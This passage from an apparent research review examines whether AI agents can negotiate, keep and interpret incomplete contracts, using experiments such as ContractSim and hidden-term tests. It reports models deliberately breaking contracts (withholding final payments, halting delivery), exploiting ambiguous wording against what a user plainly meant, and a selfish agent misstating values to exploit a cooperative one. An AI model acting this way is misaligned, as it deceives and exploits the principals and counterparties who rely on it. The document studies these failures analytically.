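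A conventional program uses the translated terms to find the caterer's most profitable plan among those with at least a 95% chance of keeping the contract. If no plan reaches 95%, it picks the most reliable one. It also calculates what the contract is worth to each side if both keep it for as long as the other does. This lets Sajja and Zimmermann judge a contract by what would happen under it rather than by how sensible it sounds. They checked the translations of all the final agreements by hand and found no errors.

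The experiment used Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model played both roles against every model, including itself, which makes nine pairings. Each pairing negotiated three times in each of six environments. Of the 162 negotiations, 159 ended in a contract.

With no uncertainty, the contracts were fairly efficient, and some could not have been changed to help one side without hurting the other. The results were much worse with high uncertainty. When values and starting cash were also low, only three of the nine pairings produced contracts that were better on average for both sides than no deal. Seven did when values and starting cash were higher. In the other four environments, all nine did.

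Across the experiment, about 15% of contracts left at least one side worse off than if it had walked away. Depending on the model, caterers also passed up better offers in 14% to 32% of agreements, and customers did in up to 28%.

A much simpler negotiating program did better. It starts with a demanding target, lowers it as the deadline approaches, and proposes random variations on the other side's last offer. Like the language models, it has no access to the other side's private information, yet it found mutually beneficial contracts even under high uncertainty. So the difficulty of the environment does not fully explain the language models' results.

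Part of the explanation is that none of their contracts contained a contingency clause. The customer's instructions said that, above a minimum of one of each dish, two portions of pasta were as good as one pizza. A clause allowing that substitution would have helped a caterer who ran short of tomatoes, but no agent added one without prompting. This is a serious problem for the simplest version of the hopeful argument, because an extra sentence took almost no effort to write and the agents had plenty of rounds in which to propose it.

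Sajja and Zimmermann then instructed the agents to be wary of default and to consider contingency clauses, and also told the caterer to be wary of supply risks. The agents wrote more clauses, but the contracts became little more reliable or complete, possibly because the agents did not know which clauses would help. A badly chosen clause can do harm. Among 240 contracts that the researchers generated by computer for the performance stage, clauses allowing deductions made 18 unattractive to at least one side.

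### Why the contracts scored 93.8% for completeness

The negotiated contracts had no contingency clauses, but they scored 93.8% on average for completeness. The score is the share of delivery rounds that the parties can expect not to be in breach, rather than the share of possible events that a contract covers. It assumes that both parties try to keep the contract and that the caterer plans well. Once a breach occurs, every later round also counts as a breach.

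Suppose a contract has a 10% chance of failing, and any failure happens in the third of five rounds. A failed contract is then in breach for three of the five rounds, so the expected share of rounds in breach is 0.10 × 0.6 = 6%, and the expected score is 94%. The average negotiated contract had a 90.0% chance of success, so a score of 93.8% is about what one would expect.

The measure reflects how rarely trouble occurs, not whether anyone would know what to do about it, so it can give a high score to a contract with an obvious gap. If a port closure made delivery impossible once in 20 years, on average halfway through the year, a one-year flour contract would spend an average of 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5% of its time in breach and would score 97.5% without mentioning ports.

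The instructions also required both agents to state every price, weekly quantity and payment, so that missing basic terms could not explain poor results. In Battigalli and Maggi's terms, the contracts left little discretion but were very rigid. ContractSim therefore shows that agents can follow an instruction to fill in the basic terms, but it provides little evidence on whether they would notice a missing term by themselves.

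### Do the agents keep their contracts?

A complete contract is of little use if the parties ignore it. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) warns that promises between AI agents may be "cheap talk", because people can start and stop them at will and they may have no lasting reputation to lose.

To test performance separately from negotiation, Sajja and Zimmermann used 180 of the computer-generated contracts instead of the ones the agents had negotiated. These varied in difficulty and in their contingency clauses. Each language model played both roles against three programmed partners. One partner always tried to keep the contract, another never performed, and a third kept it until the other side broke it and then stopped. The programs also played each other, which brought the total to 4,860 games.

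The third program is the most informative partner because it cooperates but does not let the other side exploit it indefinitely. The table shows how often each model broke the contract before this partner did. The last row shows the program's own results in the model's place.

| Player | Broke contract as customer | Customer's average payoff | Broke contract as caterer | Caterer's average profit |
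|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | $347.1 | 41.7% | $53.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | $355.8 | 16.1% | $40.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | $366.1 | 28.9% | $54.7 |
| Conditional program | 0.0% | $343.8 | 2.8% | $49.0 |

As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol kept its obligations in 83% of the weeks before any breach by the caterer, so its rate of 90% does not mean that it refused to pay most of its bills. It typically paid until all the food had arrived and the caterer had nothing left to withhold, and then withheld the final payment. In one game, Claude Opus 5 was the caterer and stopped delivering once the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients.

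A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, done with the help of a language model, classed 93.6% of customers' breaches and 55.6% of caterers' breaches as intentional. The difference is plausible, since a customer only has to pay, while a caterer can run out of ingredients. But the difficulty of keeping a contract does not explain the overall pattern. In the uncertain environments, the models broke contracts at similar rates when the chance of being able to keep them rose from about 55% to 95%, and when the contracts included more contingency clauses.

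The breaches also account for the models' higher payoffs. When Sajja and Zimmermann excluded the gains from weeks in which a model broke the contract, all three models did worse than the conditional program in both roles.

The models were better at protecting themselves. When a partner never performed, they stopped performing too in 89.5% to 100% of games. But some reacted slowly. As a caterer, Claude Opus 5 lost an average of 19.6 dollars before it gave up on a customer who never paid, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing.

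### Instructions, repeated dealing and their price

The agents in these games had instructions to put their own payoff first and none to keep their promises. Many principals might give similar instructions without realizing that these could lead agents to break contracts. The results are a good reason to be careful with such instructions, but they are not evidence that the models break contracts regardless of their instructions.

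When Sajja and Zimmermann told the agents to avoid breaking the contract first, or warned them that they might lose future contracts with the same partner if they breached, breach rates fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. General advice to plan ahead had no significant effect. The warning about future contracts changed only what the agents believed, since each game was still a single contract with a fixed end.

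A rough calculation suggests that real repetition could be a strong incentive. Breaking the contract raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average payoff as a customer by 366.1 − 343.8 = 22.3 dollars. A customer who trades with nobody keeps its 200 dollars, so losing a future contract costs 143.8 dollars. If the caterer would never deal with a customer again after a breach, and δ is the chance after each contract that there would be another, keeping the contract pays when

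δ ≥ (366.1 − 343.8) / (366.1 − 200) ≈ 0.13.

A 13% chance of another contract each time would be enough to make breach unprofitable, if no breach is more profitable than the ones GPT-5.6 Sol chose and the caterer can recognise the customer later. The bakery's owner cannot escape a bad reputation by starting a new agent if the mill knows which bakery the agent works for.

The agents in the experiment earned less when they kept contracts. With both the prohibition and the warning about future contracts, customers' payoffs fell towards those of the conditional program, and caterers' profits fell well below the program's. Part of the drop is the loss of what the agents had gained by breaking contracts. The caterers' shortfall suggests that they also planned less efficiently than the program, which calculates exactly how much to order. Principals who want honest agents may therefore have to accept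 lower profits, at least until agents plan better. Those who compare agents only by profit will tend to choose ones that break contracts.

The breach rates do not measure how the agents would handle a real gap. ContractSim barred all communication and renegotiation after signing, so in the port closure, the mill's agent could not have offered the substitute at a lower price or asked whether the bakery would take it. Withholding a final payment also breaks a term both sides understand, while the mill's right to send a substitute is unclear even to someone who wants to be fair. An agent that pays every invoice on time might still lack the shared norms that help people in such cases. Hadfield and Koh consider it an open question how to build agents that have those norms.

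## What happens when the contracting agents fill the gap themselves?

If nobody outside the deal steps in when the port closes, the mill's agent could decide that "flour" covers the substitute and load the lorry. Or the two agents could bargain over a new arrangement. The firms might also have signed a contract that states only an objective and leaves software to work out the terms as events unfold.

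### One agent acts on its own reading

Acting alone is the quickest method, and it happens to work in the week of the closure. At 400 euros a tonne, the substitute gives each firm a gain of 400 euros and is the best option available that week. But suppose that in an ordinary week the mill could also send a poor grade that costs it 340 euros a tonne and is worth 380 to the bakery. The mill's gain would rise from 500 to 600 euros, while the bakery would go from gaining 1,000 euros to losing 200. An agent that reads "flour" broadly whenever that is profitable for its firm will send the poor grade.

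Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, tested whether language models interpret ambiguous requests in favor of a goal they have been given. They told a model to keep as many gold rings (or other objects) as it could while complying with requests, and then had a user ask for "some". Llama-3.1-70B handed over a single object in 318 of 480 trials. When the researchers asked it separately what the user wanted, it always answered, correctly, more than one.

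In another test, the models applied a tax rule of the form "A and B or C", which has two readings. The researchers swapped the tax rates to see whether a model would switch readings to get the lower rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen-2.5-72B did this more than the others, although neither usually exploited the word "some". All these models are now old, and they differed so much that how often they exploited ambiguity is little guide to current agents. But the experiment shows that an agent can understand what the other side meant and still not act on it.

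### The two agents bargain again

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues left renegotiation to future work. Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied a simple form of it in *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, mainly with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. In their game, a seller can spend $8,000 adapting a machine for one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. No court can verify the adaptation, and nobody else wants the machine. Hoppe and Schmitz (2011) had run the same game in euros with people in a laboratory.

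| Contract | After the seller decides whether to adapt | Sellers who adapted (people) | Sellers who adapted (AI agents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Buyer names a price, seller accepts or refuses | 41.5% | 0% |
| Option, no renegotiation | Buyer may buy at $15,000, otherwise no sale | 90.9% | 100% |
| Option, renegotiation allowed | Buyer may buy at $15,000 or name its own price | 67.2% | 0% |

When the contract allows renegotiation, the buyer can ignore the agreed price and offer 1,000 dollars once the seller has spent 8,000 dollars adapting the machine. The seller loses 7,000 dollars by accepting and 8,000 by refusing, so a seller that cares only about profit accepts. If that seller expects the low offer, it does not adapt the machine. Many people in the seller's role adapted it anyway, which Hoppe and Schmitz explained using Hart and Moore's idea that a contract shapes what each side feels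 entitled to.

The AI agents showed almost no sign of grievance. When Yao and colleagues asked sellers that had already paid for the adaptation to respond to a low offer, all 768 accepted it. Removing the instruction to maximise profit did not change the pattern of investment. These results provide some of the missing evidence on whether grievance matters between AI agents, and they suggest that a term that protects investment when people contract with each other may have no effect when AI agents do.

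Suppose the mill may walk away and the bakery's agent makes one final offer for the substitute. If the agent behaves like these buyers, it will offer about 360 euros a tonne, the mill's agent will accept, and the bakery will get nearly all of the 800 euros. If the mill's agent makes the final offer instead, the price will be about 440 euros and the mill will get nearly everything. A bakery that expects to make the final offer will buy the blending machine, because it will also keep the whole 500 euros the machine adds, but a bakery that expects to receive the offer won't buy it. The experiment contained a similar reversal, in which every seller adapted when the seller named the price and there was no contract.

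These were one-off deals with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The bakery and the mill trade every week and could exchange many offers, so their agents might divide the gain differently.

The agents might also fail to reopen the deal at all, even when they can communicate quickly and easily. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents could revise their shared fishing rules every month. They renegotiated in only 12.2% of the rounds in which an enforced rule was provably wasteful.

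### Contracts that write their own terms

Casey and Niblett (2017), in *Self-Driving Contracts*, make the fullest case for leaving the terms to software. In the extreme version, the parties agree only on what they want to achieve and how to divide the gain. Software then gathers facts as they emerge and gives each side instructions, which Casey and Niblett call micro-directives. The contract still relies on courts for enforcement, unlike a "smart contract", which carries out its own terms.

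In their main example, a manufacturer makes desks for 500 dollars each and sells them to a dealer who can resell them for 1,000. The two agree to split the gain equally, so the price is 750 dollars. If the manufacturer's cost rises to 800 dollars, the software raises the price to 900, and each side still gets half of the smaller gain. If the cost passes 1,000 dollars, the software cancels production.

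In the week of the closure, such a contract would call for the substitute. An equal split would give a price of 400 euros a tonne. If the firms had instead agreed to keep the two-to-one split of an ordinary week, the price would be about 387 euros.

Casey and Niblett expect this to change several parts of contract law:

- Renegotiation becomes rare, because the price already adjusts to the new facts. Each side can also invest with less fear of hold-up, since the other cannot reopen the terms. A request to renegotiate suggests a mistake in the software or an attempt to manipulate it.
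- Breach means disobeying an instruction from the software. Much of what would now be a breach becomes an option with a price, as when a dental insurer charges more to customers who do not brush their teeth.
- Excuses for not performing matter less. In *Krell v. Henry*, an English case of 1903, a man had rented rooms to watch a coronation procession that was then postponed. A self-driving contract would have recognised that the rental had lost its point and divided the loss.

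In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, the option worked because the rules of the game prohibited renegotiation, which gives some support to the hold-up argument. But the researchers did not test whether real parties could bind their agents in the same way.

The software also needs information that the firms may not want to give it. Under the two-to-one split, the mill gains about 267 euros in the week of the closure. If it overstates the cost of the substitute as 380 euros a tonne instead of 360, the software sets a price of 400 euros a tonne and the mill's actual gain rises to 400 euros. Casey and Niblett suggest that an independent supplier could use sensitive data without showing it to the other side. That would keep the data secret, but it would not stop a firm from reporting false figures. They also expect parties to declare unusual preferences when they sign. The bakery would then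 have to say what a substitute is worth to it before anyone has thought of substitutes.

An objective can have gaps too. When production of the desks stops, Casey and Niblett have the manufacturer pay an amount that leaves the dealer no worse off. That amount depends on which deal is the baseline, because the dealer has lost 250 dollars a desk compared with the original deal but nothing compared with a deal that has no gain left to share.

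For Casey and Niblett, the most important question is who supplies the software. Two businesses are unlikely to trust each other's code, and a consumer cannot find an unfair term hidden in a company's code. They predict that independent suppliers will grow out of arbitration firms, insurers and platforms such as Uber, and they think governments would be better at overseeing these suppliers than at replacing them. Courts should then ask where the instructions came from and whether anyone could tamper with them, and worry less about whether a particular price looks extreme.

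### How predictable is the machine?

This case relies on predictability. Casey and Niblett compare a self-driving contract to a set of sealed envelopes, one for each possible event, that the parties fill when they sign. The parties can ask the software beforehand what it would require in any situation they can describe. In a footnote, they concede that a system that learns may come to treat similar cases differently, but reply that its answer was still determined in advance if we include the information it learned from. Even if that is right, an answer can be determined in advance without being foreseeable, and a firm needs to foresee it when setting a price.

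One can therefore object that they had a stable machine in mind, while today's agents respond to wording, earlier conversation and details of their setup. The evidence is mixed. Yao and colleagues replayed four scenarios five times, and the agents made the same decisions about investing, buying and accepting every time. Only their offers varied, between zero and the smallest possible price.

A small change of format did change the results, however. Under the renegotiable option, Claude Opus 5.5 as the seller accepted all 28 offers of zero when it had to give a written reason, but refused 21 of 65 when it only had to state a decision. Refusing an offer of zero costs the seller no money.

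These games also spelled out every rule and possible move, but nobody does that for a port closure. The objection is therefore strongest for events that nobody described in advance, which cause many of the gaps. Firms could keep the model version and its instructions fixed and test some cases before signing, but this would help with closures and strikes only if somebody thought to test them.

### States that a contract cannot tell apart

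Even perfectly predictable software can respond only to facts it can observe. Huang and colleagues build a formal argument on this limit.

Suppose a closure can be severe or mild. In a severe one, the promised flour costs the mill 470 euros a tonne and yields 300 euros, so the substitute is better because it yields 800. In a mild one, the promised flour costs 410 euros a tonne and yields 10 × (500 − 410) = 900 euros, so it is better than the substitute. The contract can refer to a closure but not to the mill's true cost, which only the mill knows.

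Huang and colleagues use "cell" for a group of states that a contract treats as one. A cell is incontractible if no single combination of actions is best in every state it contains. The port closure is an incontractible cell because always requiring the substitute is wrong in a mild closure and always requiring the promised flour is wrong in a severe one.

They then define a cooperation gap. Let W\*(ω) be the highest total payoff that is possible in state ω. Let W(M, ω) be the highest total that self-interested agents can reach in equilibrium under a mechanism M, which may include fines, bonuses, restrictions and advice. In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own action. The gap is the average shortfall across all states:

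Δ(M) = E[W\*(ω) − W(M, ω)]

The theorem states that Δ(M) is greater than zero for every mechanism that meets a condition called strict incontractibility. Δ(M) is at least the probability of the least likely state times the smallest loss from any choice other than the best one. If the two kinds of closure are equally likely, this lower bound is 0.5 × 100 = 50 euros, which equals the firms' average loss from always using the substitute.

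### What the theorem assumes

Strict incontractibility means that, in some states that can occur, no best outcome is an equilibrium. Self-interested agents in those states will therefore settle on a worse outcome. This follows almost immediately from the definition, so nearly all the difficulty is in showing that the condition holds.

The mill can make the right choice even when the contract cannot distinguish between a mild closure and a severe one. Suppose the contract requires the mill to deliver either the promised flour or a substitute in any closure, and lets the mill choose. The substitute's price is 60 euros a tonne lower because it is worth 60 euros a tonne less to the bakery. In a severe closure, the mill loses 700 euros on the promised flour and 200 on the substitute, so it sends the substitute. In a mild closure, it loses 100 euros on the promised flour and 200 on the substitute,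 so it sends the promised flour. Both choices are right because the mill knows which closure it faces, and the discount makes it take the bakery's loss into account.

In an appendix, Huang and colleagues describe two situations in which the condition does hold. In the first, cheating is always profitable and leaves the same evidence as honest performance. If no test can detect careless flour storage by the mill, any fine must apply equally to careful and careless storage, so it cannot discourage carelessness. In the second, the penalty is capped. If careless storage saves the mill 300 euros and the largest enforceable fine is 250, the mill will still be careless.

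Both situations are realistic, and economists have studied them for decades. The theorem is a useful way to describe them, but it does not prove that every incomplete contract wastes something or that Maskin and Tirole's mechanisms must fail. Huang and colleagues set those mechanisms aside because other economists doubt that parties can commit not to renegotiate.

### Giving weight to the other side's welfare

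Huang and colleagues propose to change the agents instead of the contract. A prosocial agent maximises

V = u + λW

where u is its own payoff, W is the total payoff of everyone involved, and λ measures how much it cares about the total. A selfish agent has λ = 0.

Suppose the price is fixed at 400 euros a tonne for either grade and the mill's agent chooses the grade. In a severe closure, the substitute is better both for the mill and in total, so any such agent sends it. In a mild closure, the promised flour gives the mill −100 euros and a total of 900, while the substitute gives it 400 euros and a total of 800. The agent sends the promised flour if −100 + 900λ > 400 + 800λ, which requires λ > 5. An agent with λ above 5 would therefore make the best choice in both kinds of closure.

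In a mild closure, the mill's owner is left 500 euros worse off so that the bakery is 600 euros better off. Huang and colleagues prove that everyone gains from cooperation in a strict social dilemma, where each side is always tempted to cheat but all do better if nobody does. A single mild closure does not have that structure, and the owner may never have agreed to be so generous.

### The table games and the fishing experiment

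The experiments used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B. In the "table games", two copies of the same model each chose whether to cooperate and whether to put in high or low effort. Contracts could not refer to effort, because nobody could observe it. The table shows how often the pairs reached the best joint outcome in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

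| Agents' instructions | No contract | Written contract, not enforced | Contract enforced by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise own payoff | 0.0% | 10.4% | 38.9% |
| Neither instruction | 9.2% | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| Maximise the total payoff | 99.5% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

Enforcement made the selfish agents cooperate openly in 82% of cases, but they often skimped on effort, which the contract did not cover. Under enforced contracts, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents was about 60 percentage points with hidden effort and 16 without it.

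Huang and colleagues conclude that contracts are not enough and that agents need to be prosocial. The middle row, where the models were not told to be selfish or prosocial, makes this less clear. Huang and colleagues estimate from play without a contract that four of the five models care little or nothing about others' payoffs. Yet the models reached the best outcome in almost nine out of ten games once they could make an agreement, even an unenforced one. One of the published prompts told the players to honour their commitment, which may have helped. Much of the trouble seems to come from telling agents to care only about their own payoff, as with the broken contracts in ContractSim.

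The other experiment extended GovSim, a simulation of shared resources. Five agents fish for up to 12 months in a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. The fish left each month double, up to that limit, so the group can safely take 50 tons a month, or 600 over the year. In a second version, the growth rate varies at random.

Averaged over all the contract settings, replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the group's catch by about 120 tons and kept the lake productive for about four months longer. Unenforced written contracts added only about 30 tons. Enforced contracts reduced the catch by about 28 tons when growth was predictable, because the agents set limits far below what the lake could sustain and rarely revised them. The theorem doesn't explain that loss, since an ideal rule was possible and the agents wrote a worse one.

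The prosocial instruction was also very strong. Under it, an agent that caught 10 fish while the others caught 40 would get a reward of 50. All five agents therefore had the same goal and did not have to balance their own interests against the others', so it is not surprising that they cooperated. A mill is unlikely to tell its agent to count the bakery's profit as the mill's own.

Such an agent would also be easy to exploit. Suppose the mill's agent cares only about the joint gain, while the bakery's agent is selfish. In a severe closure, the bakery's agent claims that the substitute is worth only 380 euros a tonne. The substitute then seems to yield a joint gain of 200 euros, less than the 300 from the promised flour, so the mill's agent sends the promised flour. The bakery gains 1,000 euros instead of 400, the mill loses 700 instead of gaining 400, and their joint gain falls by 500.

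Huang and colleagues acknowledge this danger and note that a single selfish agent can make a shared resource collapse. They suggest that agents could inspect each other's code before dealing. The mill would still need to know that the bakery had not changed its agent's instructions after the inspection, and the bakery might not want the inspection to reveal its price limit.

### When two copies of one model agree

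If both firms use the same model, their agents may agree very quickly on what the contract requires. Their agreement is stronger evidence that they are right if their errors are independent. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each agent is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so when they agree they are right about 94% of the time (0.64 / 0.68). If they are copies that always give the same answer, they are right only 80% of the time when they agree.

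A shared bias could easily go unnoticed. If the model tends to treat every unqualified promise as absolute, both copies will conclude that the mill owes the promised flour. The firms will lose 500 euros in a severe closure, and no disagreement will alert either owner.

Copies of the same model can still pursue opposite interests. When Claude Opus 5.5 played both roles in the experiment by Yao and colleagues, the buyer offered its copy almost nothing, as it did with other models. But neither side knew which model it was facing, so the result does not show what copies would do if they recognised each other.

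The same experiment suggests a way to detect a shared bias. With the original numbers, a seller could get the right answer from a crude rule, such as adapting whenever the option price exceeds the cost. The researchers changed the prices so that such rules gave the wrong answer. Of the 185 sellers that would have lost money by adapting, 184 did not adapt, so the agents in this experiment seem to have agreed because they did the calculation. The bakery and the mill could run a similar test by lowering the substitute's value to 380 euros and checking whether both copies stop recommending it.

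This works only when there is a correct answer to compare with. A claim about what the two owners would have wanted is harder to test. Arbel and Hoffman do not expect a contract's visible terms to be good evidence of what the owners would have wanted when AI agents drafted it. If two copies of a model agree about a term missing from a contract that the model wrote, they may only be reproducing the way it usually writes contracts.

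## Can a language model acting as a neutral judge recover the missing term?

The bakery and the mill could ask a model judge that works for neither of them. Its answer would be hard to check, because a real gap comes with no record of what the parties would have agreed. Arbel and Hoffman avoided this problem by taking signed contracts, hiding a term the parties had negotiated, and asking readers to predict it from the rest of the document.

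### The hidden-term experiment

The first part of the experiment used three contracts from American court files. For each one, Arbel and Hoffman wrote a dispute that the hidden term would have settled:

- **Artist:** A rapper cancels a show after a fall. The hidden term gives the booking agency its commission anyway, unless the agency's own gross negligence caused the cancellation.
- **Contingency fee:** An injured worker hires lawyers for a share of any payout, then accepts a 60,000-dollar settlement the next day without telling them. The hidden term entitles the lawyers to their full share.
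- **Bottles:** A tea company tells its supplier that it expects to need about 110,000 extra bottles, and later refuses to take them. The hidden term lets the supplier charge for bottles it made because of a forecast, even without a purchase order.

Readers chose among four answers in random order, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The readers were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, and 48 lawyers and judges with a median of 18.5 years in practice. Six language models, all since overtaken by newer ones, also took part, with 20 runs each: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 and GLM 5.1.

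| Readers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Members of the public | 55% |
| Lawyers and judges | 59% |
| Six language models | 88% |

The models ranged from 70% for GLM 5.1 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6. The lawyers' small lead over the public was not statistically significant.

The bottles contract is the closest of the three to the flour contract, and the models did worst on it. They were right in 84 of 120 runs (70%), about the same as the public. The lawyers did worse than the public, mostly because they assumed that only a signed purchase order could bind the tea company. That is a sensible guess for such contracts in general, but it was wrong for this one.

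Readers who answered correctly then got a second question about the details of the hidden term. In the bottles case, the question was what the supplier could charge. The hidden term let the supplier choose between the current market price and the cost of materials plus storage. The models missed this answer in all 84 runs where they had answered the first question correctly, and in 81 of those they chose the price listed in the contract's first section. Across the three cases, the models got both questions right 54% of the time, compared with about 26% for people. A judge has to set an amount as well as pick a winner, so these lower scores may be more relevant than those for the first question alone.

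Arbel and Hoffman then repeated the test on 119 commercial contracts that companies had filed with the American securities regulator, mostly in 2026. The same six models averaged 87%, with individual scores between 84% and 92%. Memorization does not seem to explain these results, because two of the models did as well on the 112 contracts that appeared after their training data ended as on the whole set. Scores varied a lot by type of contract, from 98% for promissory notes to 76% for employment agreements and 61% for indemnification terms, which determine who covers certain losses.

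### How much comes from the contract itself?

A model could do well on this test just by knowing what such contracts usually contain. To check this, Arbel and Hoffman gave the models only the contract's title and the dispute. Accuracy on the three original cases fell from 88% to 68%. Guessing would score 25%, so about two thirds of the models' advantage over guessing (43 of 63 percentage points) remained without the text. This fits Arbel and Hoffman's estimate that two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about deals and one third from the wording of the particular contract.

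The average covers large differences between cases. Withholding the text did not reduce accuracy in the bottles and contingency fee cases, but in the artist case it reduced it almost to chance.

In another test, Arbel and Hoffman redrafted each contract to favour the other side and kept the questions the same. The models' predictions shifted, but their accuracy dropped to 60%, and Arbel and Hoffman call them "excessively obstinate". The models had the same weakness on the 119 contracts. They were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden clause followed normal practice or the law's default rule, but 59.8% of the time when it departed from them. (A model sorted the clauses, so these figures are approximate.) These rates imply that about four in five of the clauses were conventional, which helps to explain the high overall score. All six models missed the same five contracts, each of which reversed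 a convention. One was a licence that let the licensee pass its rights to anyone without asking.

Arbel and Hoffman point out that 60% is still higher than any group of people scored. This comparison seems weak to us because people answered only the three original disputes, on which lawyers scored 59%. Nobody knows how lawyers would do on the unusual clauses.

In a further test, Arbel and Hoffman used 145 contracts and asked models a yes-or-no question about who should win. They picked out the disputes that models usually got wrong without seeing the contract. Reading the contract raised accuracy on these disputes from 26% to 49%, which shows that the models were using the text. But random guessing would be right half the time, so here the contract only stopped the models from being misled. On an earlier and less selective set of 60 contracts, reading the text raised accuracy from 76% to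 82%.

### From a hidden term to one that nobody considered

Arbel and Hoffman believe that if models can recover terms the parties wrote, they can probably recover many that the parties never wrote. They acknowledge that their task is closest to a case in which the parties agreed on a term but failed to write it down. They think it also approximates a case in which the parties would readily have agreed if they had thought about the issue. The task reveals little about parties who disagreed or did not want a court to fill the gap.

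Models may do worse on events that nobody considered, because the other terms were not written with those events in mind. When parties negotiate a term, they adjust other terms to fit it. An artist who must pay commission on cancelled shows may bargain for a lower rate, for example, and a careful reader can infer the missing term from the rate. Sometimes the remaining text also contains part of the answer, as when another section of the artist contract stated that a cancellation would not affect the agency's right to commission. The bakery and the mill, by contrast, never discussed ports, so neither the price of 400 euros nor any other term reflects a decision about them.

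On the other hand, parties tend to leave out obvious terms and write down those that are not obvious, so real gaps could be easier to fill than hidden terms. Arbel and Hoffman mention this, but they also note that models have seen the usual kinds of written terms many times, and that court disputes may involve an unusual number of surprises and disagreements. They are not sure which effects are stronger.

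The four answers also make the task easier, because in a real dispute someone has to think of the possible terms first. When the models had to write the missing clause for the 145 contracts, another model graded them as successful 53% of the time given only the dispute and 61% given the contract as well.

A closer test might have a model read a contract and predict how the parties later amended it to deal with an event they had missed. This test would still be imperfect, because an amendment also depends on which side has more bargaining power by then. For now, the experiment is good evidence that models can supply a conventional term that the parties took for granted, but much weaker evidence that they can supply a term for an event like the port closure.

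### Objections to model judges

The legal scholars James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) that no experiment can show whether a model interprets legal texts correctly, because "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". Arbel and Hoffman reply that a hidden term provides one, at least in contract law, where the main aim is to find out what the parties intended. Their reply works for terms that the parties wrote, but the objection still has force for a real gap, because there is no signed clause to check the model's answer against.

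Another legal scholar, Jonathan Choi, argues in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* that language models' legal judgments depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, the method used to extract the answer, and the choice of model. Arbel and Hoffman reanalysed Choi's figures for GPT-4.1, which had answered 2,000 rewordings of each of five legal questions. They estimate that the verdict changed in at most 3% of rewordings on two of the questions, 2% to 9% on a third, and 28% to 52% on the other two.

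Arbel and Hoffman fairly point out that all five questions came from hard-fought appeals, and that people disagree with each other about as much as the models do. But easy cases tend to settle, so the questions that reach a model judge are likely to be contested too. Arbel and Hoffman's own data also give some support to Choi. When they asked separately, in the yes-or-no test, whether each party should win, the two answers were consistent only about 85% of the time.

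The models' mistakes overlap, so using several helps less than one might expect. All six models missed 5 of the 119 contracts. If each had erred independently 13% of the time, all six would have missed the same contract only about once in 200,000. Still, when all six gave the same answer, they were usually right (87 of 89 contracts). The two exceptions were both unconventional clauses, where a party would most need the judge to read its contract carefully.

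Critics also worry that a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. Arbel and Hoffman respond that many people suspect the same of human judges, and that their method at least makes it possible to test the model's answers.

They would let each side submit a model's prediction as evidence, along with the model's version, the prompt, the settings and any tools the model could use. The other side could then run its own query. A judge would still decide the case, and would have to tell the parties before consulting a model privately.

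### Choice of Model clauses

A party that can pick the model after a dispute begins can try several and present the answer that helps it most. To prevent this, Arbel and Hoffman propose "Choice of Model" clauses, which name the model that will interpret the contract and the procedure for questioning it, much as contracts already name a governing law or a dictionary.

If the clause names a model but no version, Arbel and Hoffman would apply the latest version, as courts have done with industry rules that a contract cites without a date. Firms that want the version available at signing would have to specify it, but the provider might withdraw it before they need it. Firms that prefer a panel of models need a rule for ties, because on 8 of the 119 contracts no answer won a strict majority of the six models.

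These clauses would also let firms leave a gap knowing how it would probably be filled. Before signing, both firms could run the draft through the chosen model, have it suggest events that the contract does not cover, and see how it would fill each gap. Suppose the model predicts that the mill must deliver the promised flour even if a port closes, and the firms sign without adding a clause. If both are content with that answer, Arbel and Hoffman see a strong argument for enforcing it. But the mill may dislike the answer and keep quiet because it could lose the deal by raising the subject. Arbel and Hoffman think courts would then have to decide whether signing with knowledge of the prediction counts as consent.

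Testing drafts in this way could prevent many accidental gaps, but it would help the owners less if only their agents saw the predictions. The choice of model could also favour one side. A mill that sells to hundreds of bakeries can afford to find out which model favours sellers most, but a small bakery probably can't afford to find out which one favours buyers.

### When machines wrote the contract

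In Arbel and Hoffman's account, the visible terms of a contract help predict a hidden one because people traded the terms off against each other. They therefore doubt that their method would work on contracts written by AI agents, which may combine terms quite differently.

A language model could score well at recovering missing terms in contracts between AI agents just by knowing how models usually write, so a high score would not be enough to justify using it as a judge. A more useful test would hide part of a principal's instructions and check whether the judge could recover it from the contract and the remaining instructions. If the judge could not, the contract would be poor evidence of what the principal wanted.

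### A model judge in a board game

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* tested a model judge on agreements that AI agents had made with each other. Its benchmark, CT-Bench, is a game in which two players cross a 4 × 4 board from one corner to the opposite one. Each move uses up a chip of the same colour as the square the player enters. One player starts with 14 red chips, the other with 14 blue chips, and each also has two green ones. Players who reach the far corner score 20 points plus 5 for every chip they have left, and the others score nothing.

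On many boards, at least one player cannot get across without chips of the other colour. In the main version of the game, players promise to pay for some of each other's moves, and can later break those promises. Before the game starts, they may also negotiate one of three types of binding contract:

- **Squares, in code:** The judge turns the negotiated terms into a list of squares that each player will pay for. Both players confirm the list, and a program then carries it out.
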